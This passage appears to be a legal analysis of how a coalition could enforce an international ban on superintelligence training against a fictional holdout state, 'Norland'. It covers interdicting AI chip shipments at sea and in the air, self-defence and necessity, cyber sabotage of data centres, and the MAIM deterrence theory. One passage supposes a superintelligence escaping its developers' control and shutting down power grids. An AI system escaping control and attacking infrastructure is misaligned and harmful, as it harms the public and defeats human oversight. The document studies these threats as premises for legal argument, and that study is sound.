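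In September 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use force to board certain ships suspected of carrying North Korean goods. It dropped the idea during negotiations with China and Russia, and resolution 2375 again required consent. That December, in resolution 2397, the Council ordered states to seize ships in their ports, and allowed them to seize ships in their territorial waters, if there were reasonable grounds to believe the ships had helped North Korea evade sanctions.

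The Council went further over Libya in June 2016, when it let states search ships on the high seas that they suspected of breaking the arms embargo. They could do so without the flag state's consent, provided they first made a good-faith effort to obtain it. The authority proved hard to use against a powerful flag state. In November 2020 German soldiers on an EU mission began searching a Turkish ship after Turkey had gone several hours without answering a request for consent. When Turkey objected, they stopped the search and left.

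An order to prevent supplies reaching Norland would oblige the flag state to act, but it would not let a coalition warship act in its place. For that, the Council would need to add a paragraph such as this:

> *Authorizes* Member States to inspect any vessel on the high seas that they have reasonable grounds to believe is carrying AI chips to Norland, after seeking the flag state's consent and allowing four hours for a reply, and to seize such chips.

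### The tanker boardings of 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently tested these rules on the shadow fleet, a large group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners that carry oil in defiance of Western sanctions. On 10 December 2025 American forces seized the *Skipper* under a warrant from a federal judge. The ship appeared to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denied it, which left the ship stateless, according to Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*. Ten days later the United States intercepted another tanker, the *Centuries*, apparently with the consent of its flag state, Panama, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

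The hardest case was the *Bella 1*, which escaped an American boarding party in the Caribbean on 20 December and headed across the Atlantic. The crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered the ship under a new name, the *Marinera*. Russia formally asked the United States to end the chase and sent a naval vessel (Johnson 2026, *Sanctions*). American forces seized the tanker anyway on 7 January 2026, with British help. The White House said it had "deemed" the ship stateless for flying a false flag.

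That claim is hard to defend. McLaughlin, in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, points out that a ship may change flag during a voyage if there is a real change of registry. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that other states cannot reject a registration on the ground that the link is too weak. McLaughlin acknowledges that the United States may have had unpublished information.

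Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, in *Interceptions in the high seas*, consider the seizure illegal and argue that a country's own sanctions cannot give it authority over a foreign ship on the high seas. *US Ship Seizure in the Caribbean*, by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls the campaign "hybrid lawfare", in which warrants come after the seizures.

European navies have mostly been more cautious. On 13 November 2026 EU forces boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, found that it was flying a false flag and let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026). On 1 December Spanish commandos boarded the *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman, found that it had no valid flag and released it too. They boarded it under Article 110, which does not automatically allow a navy to seize a ship for breaking sanctions, as gCaptain's *EU Releases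 Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains.

Lawyers disagree about what a navy may do once it confirms that a ship is stateless. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes two theories. Under the first, any state may apply its laws to the ship, since no flag state protects it. Under the second, the boarding state needs a further connection, such as the nationality of the crew or the owner. Britain and the United States favour the first theory, but state practice is not consistent enough to settle the matter.

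Britain first seized a shadow fleet tanker in June 2026, when Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, which flew Cameroon's flag, in the English Channel. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) gives Article 110 as the legal basis but reports that the boarding took place in British territorial waters, where that article does not apply. Ministers had identified a power in a 2018 sanctions law, according to Global Sanctions' *UK press release on sanctioned vessels in UK waters* (2026), but a national law cannot by itself remove the right of innocent passage. Britain's better argument would be that the right belongs to "ships of all States", so a ship without a nationality does not have it.

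On 4 December 2026 a group of mostly European governments agreed in Paris to board and inspect more shadow-fleet tankers. Their statement is a political commitment and adds no legal power, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. Ukraine warns that more of these tankers are switching to the Russian flag, and Russia's navy has begun escorting some of them.

These boardings are weaker precedents for the coalition than their number suggests. Governments have usually claimed that the ship had no valid flag or that its flag state consented, which implies that they needed one or the other. A well-run container ship carrying AI chips would probably have a valid flag, so the coalition would likely need the flag state's consent.

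An American raid in November 2025 is closer to Norland's case. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reported that special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, removed goods with civilian and military uses bound from China to Iran, destroyed them, and let the ship continue. The UN sanctions on Iran that Western governments regard as restored allow inspections at sea if the flag state consents, and require states to seize any banned goods they find. No similar list of banned goods exists for Norland, so even if the raid was lawful under those sanctions, it would not be a precedent for taking Norland's chips.

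Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues warn that other governments may copy such seizures. They note that Iranian forces recently tried to board an American-flagged tanker in the Strait of Hormuz. The coalition's own chips and chip-making machines also travel abroad, and Norland's friends could stop them on equally weak grounds.

### In the air

A state has more control over aircraft crossing its territory than over ships crossing its territorial sea. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives each state complete sovereignty over its airspace, and aircraft have no general right of innocent passage. Scheduled airlines need permission to fly over, though many governments have granted it to one another through a separate agreement. Charter flights may cross without asking first, but the state below can require them to land.

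Article 16 lets the authorities search an aircraft once it has landed. In December 2009 Thailand found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane that had stopped in Bangkok to refuel. Article 35 allows a state to ban particular goods from aircraft above its territory for reasons of public order and safety, as long as it treats its own and foreign aircraft alike. A coalition member could therefore forbid all airlines from carrying AI chips to non-parties through its airspace.

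If the pilot ignores an order to land, the state has few lawful ways to enforce it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, governments added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state could still send fighters to escort the plane, complain to the country that registered it and ban the airline.

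No state has a general right to stop a foreign civil aircraft over the high seas, and Article 110 covers only ships. In October 1985 American fighters forced an Egyptian airliner to land in Sicily because it was carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Egypt's president called the interception piracy. The United States at least had the excuse that the hijackers had just taken part in a murder, which would not apply to a Norland plane carrying computer parts.

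The 2010 Beijing Convention requires its parties to criminalise the illicit transport by air of materials for weapons of mass destruction, but it does not cover ordinary AI chips.

### Why chips are harder to stop than weapons

Norland's order would fit on one large aircraft. H100s often come in servers that hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kilograms.

5,000 chips ÷ 8 = 625 servers

625 servers × 130 kilograms = about 81 tonnes

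A Boeing 747 freighter can carry more than 100 tonnes. If the reseller shipped the chips on separate circuit cards, the order would weigh less than 10 tonnes and could travel as ordinary air freight on several flights. The coalition might have only a few hours to find the plane and persuade a government along its route to act.

Inspectors also have to recognise the chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. Even a correctly labelled chip could be going to a hospital or a weather service. A missile's purpose is usually obvious, but an AI processor's depends on how many others the buyer connects to it. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is two ordinary servers. A buyer could split a large order into many small ones that would each look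 harmless.

No widely accepted treaty lists AI chips as goods that states must keep from others. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 exporting countries coordinate their controls on sensitive goods, covers some powerful computers. But it only recommends that members license exports, and a cargo is not contraband just because its export needs a licence. The Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) recognised in a joint statement that AI can create new proliferation challenges. That statement might help justify stopping a shipment of computers intended for designing nuclear warheads, but not one intended for training a chatbot.

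Norland may not need a shipment, because it can rent computing time on chips in another country. Only data would then cross the border, so a navy would have no ship to board.

### Changing the flag on Norland's shipment

Suppose a ship carrying the chips from the reseller's country to Norland will pass through a coalition member's waters. If the Security Council has not acted, the coalition's options depend on where the ship is registered.

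| Where the ship is | Coalition member's flag | Third country's flag | Norland's flag | No valid flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition port | Search it and hold the chips | Search it and hold the chips | Search it and hold the chips, unless it is a warship or other immune government ship | Search it and hold the chips |
| Coalition territorial sea, passing through | Board if the flag state consents | Board only if that country consents | Let it pass unless Norland consents | Board, on the view that it has no right of innocent passage |
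| High seas | Board if the flag state consents | Board only if that country consents | Let it pass unless Norland consents | Board to check nationality; taking the chips is disputed |

The ship on the planned voyage would fly a third country's flag, so the coalition should ask that country for consent before the ship leaves. The request should cover seizing the chips as well as boarding, because consent to a search does not include consent to a seizure.

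The coalition could also ask the third country to strike the ship from its register. If the ship then had no flag, a warship could board it to check. But Norland could register the ship online mid-voyage, as Russia did with the *Marinera*. After a real change of registry, the ship would be under Norland's exclusive authority, and the coalition could no longer get consent from a friendlier government.

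A mistaken seizure could bring the coalition before a court unusually quickly. The Law of the Sea Convention lets its parties take many disputes to a tribunal without a new agreement. In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship. The Netherlands asked the international tribunal for an urgent order on 21 October, and on 22 November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew once the Netherlands had posted a bond. Russia refused to take part in the case, but it freed the crew under an amnesty in December and released the ship the following year. The flag state of a ship carrying Norland's chips could seek a similar order against most coalition members, but not against the United States, which is not a party to the Convention.

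The coalition would do better to try the method that worked with the *BBC China* and ask the shipowner to divert the ship. The owner probably has insurers, banks and other customers in coalition countries, and may not want to lose them over one cargo. If the owner agrees and the flag state does not object, the ship can sail to a coalition port, where customs officers have the authority that a warship's crew lacks at sea.

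## Sabotage, force and the pleas of self-defence and necessity

If the embargo and the efforts to stop shipments fail and Norland starts training, a coalition member might consider disabling the data centre with a cyber operation or bombing it. Article XII of the MIRI draft is meant to authorise both, but it cannot do so against Norland, so the member would need a justification from general international law. Without Security Council authorisation, it would have to plead self-defence or necessity. On the facts given so far, neither plea would justify an airstrike at any point in the training run.

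### Article XII, clause by clause

In paragraph 1, the members invoke the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and state that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. They also recognise that superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them. They can adopt that view for themselves, but it does not bind Norland, and a court would decide independently whether Article 51 applied.

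Paragraph 2 lets a member take "Protective Actions" against a state that only "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence. In the law of self-defence, "imminent" describes an attack, but here it describes the start of a project. The draft likewise measures proportionality against what is needed to stop the project. A member could therefore satisfy the paragraph years before anyone faced an attack. The paragraph also requires a violation of the draft's other articles, and a state that never accepted those articles cannot violate them.

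Several other paragraphs are looser than the general law they would operate alongside.

| Paragraph | The MIRI draft | General international law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lists cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes together | Each needs its own justification, since a strike is force and some sabotage is not |
| 4 | Members minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" | Attacks on civilian objects are forbidden |
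| 6 | The acting member publishes a statement as soon as security permits | A state using self-defence must report to the Security Council immediately |
| 7 | Action ends once the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the chips or other assets are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or the acting member decides that the threat has abated. Measures by the Security Council are not on the list | Self-defence ends when it is no longer necessary, or once the Council has taken the necessary measures |
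| 9 | The Executive Council reviews the action, and the United States and China must both agree on any finding | A state is not the final judge of its own use of force |

The rule on civilian objects could by itself make it illegal to bomb a chatbot company's data centre, even if a member had a valid claim of self-defence against Norland. A commercial data centre is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* applies the same distinction to nuclear sites, where striking a purely civilian facility would be illegal.

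In paragraph 8, the members promise not to retaliate against one another and say they will not regard a measured Protective Action as aggression. The promise does not bind Norland, and the treaty cannot take away Norland's rights. If a member bombed the data centre unlawfully, Norland could defend itself, ask its allies for help and demand compensation.

The promise is doubtful even between members. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) explains that when a state commits aggression, every other state must refuse to assist it or recognise its results as lawful, and must cooperate to end it. These duties come from a peremptory norm, so members could not escape them by agreeing in advance to call a strike something else.

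### The draft's precedents and its openness about force

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the Charter as an example of international law codifying states' ability to protect themselves. But Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council, and no government can exercise it alone, even one with a permanent seat.

Their other examples are no better as legal authority. Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was reportedly an American and Israeli operation, but neither government publicly claimed a legal right to carry it out. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, they argued that earlier Council resolutions still authorised force. Russia and China disagreed, but both sides were arguing about what the Council had permitted.

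Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave such actions implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made them explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when governments know what to expect. Writing the power down also let them add limits on its misuse. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise recommends clear warnings, so that no government miscalculates and has to be stopped by force.

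This openness creates a legal risk, because the Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that a threat is unlawful if using the threatened force would be unlawful. A general treaty clause is probably too vague to count as a threat against Norland, but telling Norland in a note that missiles would hit the data centre on day 30 would be specific enough.

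### When a state may use force in self-defence

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter makes two exceptions that matter here. The Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the ICJ held that only the gravest forms of force count as an armed attack, and that supplying rebels with weapons does not.

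Read literally, Article 51 requires an attack to have begun. Many governments, including those of the United States and Britain, accept that a state may act earlier if an attack is imminent. The ICJ has never decided the point.

The usual test for imminence comes from a dispute over the steamer *Caroline*, which had been carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada, seized the ship on the American side and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be no greater than necessary.

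A distant danger does not meet this test, however serious it is. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Institute of International Law (2026) repeated its view that the law allows no "preventive" self-defence. It said that only the Security Council may authorise force where there is only a threat of attack. In 2005, the ICJ similarly ruled against Uganda's military intervention in the Congo, holding that Article 51 does not let a state use force merely to protect what it sees as its security interests.

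Norland's training run is several steps away from an attack. The training would have to produce a superintelligence, Norland would have to use it as a weapon or lose control of it, and the system would then have to do serious harm abroad. If a coalition could prove only that training was under way, it would not have shown that any of these steps would follow.

### Imminence as the last chance to act

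D'Alessandra describes two ways of understanding imminence. The temporal approach requires an attack to be about to happen, while the contextual approach requires only that the defending state have a "last window of opportunity" to prevent one.

Superintelligence illustrates the case for the contextual approach. Webster wrote at a time when a government could watch an invasion force gather, but a superintelligence might disable its opponents' defences before they knew it was hostile. In that case, a right to act only once they knew would be useless. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states consider the probability and scale of an attack, and whether they are likely to have another chance to stop it. The British government endorsed these factors in 2017.

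Opponents reply that this reading leaves almost no limit on force. The last good chance to destroy a dangerous capability usually comes before the other state has finished building it, when nobody can know how it would be used. A government could therefore justify attacking almost any rival that was becoming stronger. If the run gave the coalition a right to bomb Norland, a state that feared American military AI would have had the same right to bomb American laboratories before the treaty, when many of them were training larger models.

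The objection is convincing against using the last-chance test to excuse a lack of evidence about the attack itself, but it does not defeat a narrower version of the test. If Norland had decided to attack its neighbours with the finished system, they might reasonably act at the last moment when defence was still possible, even if the attack was some weeks away. They would need evidence of that decision, and the International Bar Association notes that the state using force bears the burden of showing imminence.

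### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Many supporters of a ban fear that Norland will lose control of the AI it builds, not that it will attack anyone. It is doubtful that such an accident could ever count as an armed attack by Norland.

The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, but other governments treated it as a disaster rather than a Soviet attack. The ICJ also looked for hostile intent in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf and claimed self-defence, citing a missile strike and mines that had damaged ships. Among other weaknesses in the American case, the judges found no proof that the mines were meant for American vessels.

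Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines AI systems that cause unintended harm, such as a drone that misidentifies its target. He observes that lawyers have paid little attention to intention because a state's intention is usually obvious when it fires a conventional weapon. Marques argues that evidence of intention may not exist for AI, so the law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability. That approach would help the coalition, since Norland would have received many warnings. But Buchan's examples involve a state using AI to carry out an operation in another country, whereas Norland would be training a model at home. Proof that Norland had caused harm would still not prove an armed attack.

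A lawyer for the coalition might instead treat the AI as the attacker. Since September 2001, several governments have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unable or unwilling to stop them. If a superintelligence escaped and began shutting down power grids, and Norland could not control it, a strike on the computers running it might be defensible on similar grounds. Other governments reject this theory even for terrorist groups. The theory also requires an existing attacker, so it gives little support for bombing the computers used to develop an unfinished model.

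### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also recognised the right of all states to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and Norland would surely cite that passage.

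The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) quotes the American explanation that a state's military capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. The coalition could point out that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections, whereas Norland admits no inspectors. This might make Norland's purpose more suspicious, but its capability would still not be an attack.

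States were less united in their reactions to the strikes on Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, saying that this was the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. American intelligence had reported that Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. At the emergency meeting that day, only Israel clearly supported the American action. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied its legality. Britain called Iran's programme a serious threat and said that it had not taken part, as Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) recounts.

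The United States and Israel launched a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026, which killed Iran's supreme leader. The targets again included nuclear facilities, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Statement on the Recent Developments in the Middle East* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres condemned the strikes and cited Article 2 of the Charter, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Britain, France and Germany again said only that they had not participated, while Canada and Australia expressed support for stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

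Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli scholars, suggested that these mild reactions showed a wider dissatisfaction with the ban on force. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply from a Stanford research centre, calls the campaign a clear violation of the Charter. The reactions are weak evidence of law for the coalition to rely on. Canada and Australia endorsed a goal in their statements without claiming that international law permitted the strikes. Governments may also have kept quiet because they feared American tariffs or depended on American protection.

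The American justification helps the coalition even less. In April 2026, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the campaign continued an armed conflict with Iran dating from at least June 2025. Just Security notes that his opinion did not rely on an imminent Iranian attack. Even if his argument were correct, it would not apply to Norland, which has had no hostilities with anyone.

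The response to such attacks has softened since 1981, so a coalition that bombed Norland might suffer few political consequences. But China, which helps lead the coalition in this example, objected in 2025. It would have to explain why it accepted an argument against Norland that it had rejected when it was used against Iran.

### Necessity

Necessity can excuse a state that breaks an obligation to avert a disaster, even if the state it harms has done nothing wrong. The plea therefore seems to suit the coalition, because it requires neither an attack nor a prior breach by Norland. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets strict conditions:

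- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
- The obligation must not exclude the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in March 1967. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. But the owner had already abandoned the ship, and Britain was not attacking another state's territory.

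The ICJ applied the conditions for necessity strictly to Hungary in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*, the 1997 Danube dam case. Hungary said it had abandoned the project because it feared damage to water supplies and wildlife. The judges accepted that a state has an essential interest in its environment, but found that the feared damage was too uncertain and remote in 1989, when Hungary stopped work. They also found that Hungary could have dealt with the risks in other ways and had helped to bring about the situation.

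The coalition could use the court's remark in the judgment that a danger far in the future can still be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Someone convinced that any superintelligence would kill everyone could argue that the danger becomes inevitable once training ends. A court would want evidence of this, and estimates of extinction risk around 10 percent fall well short of certainty.

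Even strong evidence would probably not excuse an airstrike. Article 26 of the 2001 articles bars any such excuse for breaching peremptory norms, including the ban on aggression. Article 51 of the Charter already provides an exception for emergencies, but it requires an armed attack, and allowing a plea of necessity would make that requirement pointless. The Commission's commentary says that Article 25, which contains the plea of necessity, is not meant to cover conduct already regulated by the rule in question, and gives the use of force as an important example.

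A minority view is slightly more permissive. Roberto Ago, who worked on the subject for the Commission, suggested in 1980 that necessity might cover uses of force too small to be aggression. Belgium pleaded necessity for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, but the ICJ dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the plea. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". A government convinced that extinction was close might take the same view of its own use of force, admit the breach and offer compensation. Admitting the breach would at least avoid creating a legal exception for other states to use.

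### Sabotage by computer

A cyber operation breaks different rules depending on its effects. Buchan writes that an operation causing physical harm to people or property can be a use of force, just as a missile strike can. A growing number of governments say the same of operations that cause comparable harm to data or computer systems. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, treats physical damage of the kind Stuxnet caused as enough to make an operation a use of force, and some of its experts considered Stuxnet an armed attack.

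Below that level, governments disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain said in 2018 that it is not a separate rule, and American defence lawyers have taken a similar view. France, Germany, China and the African Union treat it as binding, though they do not all agree on what breaks it. The two governments leading the coalition would therefore start from different positions.

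All of them accept the rule against intervention. As long as no law forbids the run, the rule protects Norland's AI policy from coercion. Wrecking a project may not count as coercion, however, if nobody demands a change of policy.

| Effect on Norland | Probable legal result |
|---|---|
| Someone copies information about the run | No general ban on spying, though some governments consider any intrusion a breach of sovereignty |
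| The run stops for a few days and can resume | Breach of sovereignty on most governments' view, and possibly unlawful intervention |
| The model is lost but the equipment still works | The same, and force on the view of a growing number of governments |
| Chips or buildings suffer serious physical damage | Force |
| People die in a resulting fire | Force, and an armed attack if the harm is grave enough |

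A member might defend a temporary interruption as a countermeasure if Norland had already breached its duty to prevent harm, or as necessity if the evidence of danger was very strong. Neither defence would be available for sabotage that amounted to force. Keeping the operation secret would make responsibility harder to prove but would not make the operation lawful.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

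Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different basis for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to lead Google, and Wang led the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that any state making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They called the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

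MAIM is a theory about how governments will behave, and most of the debate has been about whether the threats would be credible and the stalemate stable. The theory does not depend on a treaty, so supporters could apply it to Norland as easily as to the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors would say that rivals have the option of sabotage whether or not it is legal.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails legally. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it can at least present as self-defence, whereas MAIM involves threatening to strike first at an unfinished project. A Just Security analysis of American strikes in Syria notes that international law gives no right to use force to deter an attack. An adversary's means of attack also do not become a lawful target just because it has acquired them. Threats of airstrikes under MAIM would therefore usually breach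 Article 2(4), while threats to interrupt a project without using force would raise the questions about sovereignty and intervention.

MAIM could also be used against the coalition's own members. If fear of a rival's progress justified sabotage, Norland could claim the same right against any government that kept a large AI programme under a treaty exception.

### Norland on day 1 and day 70

At the end of day 1, Norland has performed about 7×10^23 operations and is still below the treaty's ceiling. By the end of day 70 it has performed about 4.8×10^25, 97 percent of the planned run, with a little over two days left. In this scenario, the Council has not acted and nobody has evidence of a plan to attack.

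| Plea | Day 1 | Day 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence, with an attack about to happen | Fails because there is no attack in sight | Fails for the same reason, since finishing a model is not an attack |
| Self-defence, as the last chance to act | Fails because other chances remain | Fails without evidence that Norland plans an attack |
| Necessity, for an airstrike | Fails | Almost certainly fails, because necessity does not excuse aggression |
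| Necessity, for a short interruption without physical damage | Fails because the coalition can still try other means | Arguable if tests show a grave danger that nothing else can prevent |

Waiting helps the coalition's case less than it might expect. Diplomacy may have failed by day 70, but if members spent those ten weeks without asking for talks or going to the Council, Norland could argue that they had created their own emergency. A late strike would also be hard to justify as necessary if it could not remove the danger, and it might not, since Norland could have stored a copy of the model elsewhere.

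New evidence could change the answer. Suppose that on day 70 a defector brings test results showing that the unfinished model can disable a neighbour's air defences, together with signed orders to use it for an invasion on day 75. The neighbour would then have evidence that Norland had decided on an armed attack and that very little time remained to stop it. On the contextual view of imminence, the neighbour could strike the data centre if no milder step would work, and it would have to report to the Council at once. Without the orders, the test results would prove only a dangerous capability, which was the basis for the strike on Osirak. They would still be a strong reason to call an emergency meeting of the Council, and could support the plea of necessity for a brief interruption.

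If a member bombed the data centre without such evidence, the strike would probably be an armed attack, and Norland would have the right of self-defence. Iran cited the Charter's self-defence clause to justify its retaliation after further American strikes in June 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026). Norland could use only the force needed to stop the attack and prevent its immediate repetition, and it could not bomb coalition members that had taken no part. In February, Guterres condemned Iran too, for attacks that violated the territory of Bahrain and other states in the region.
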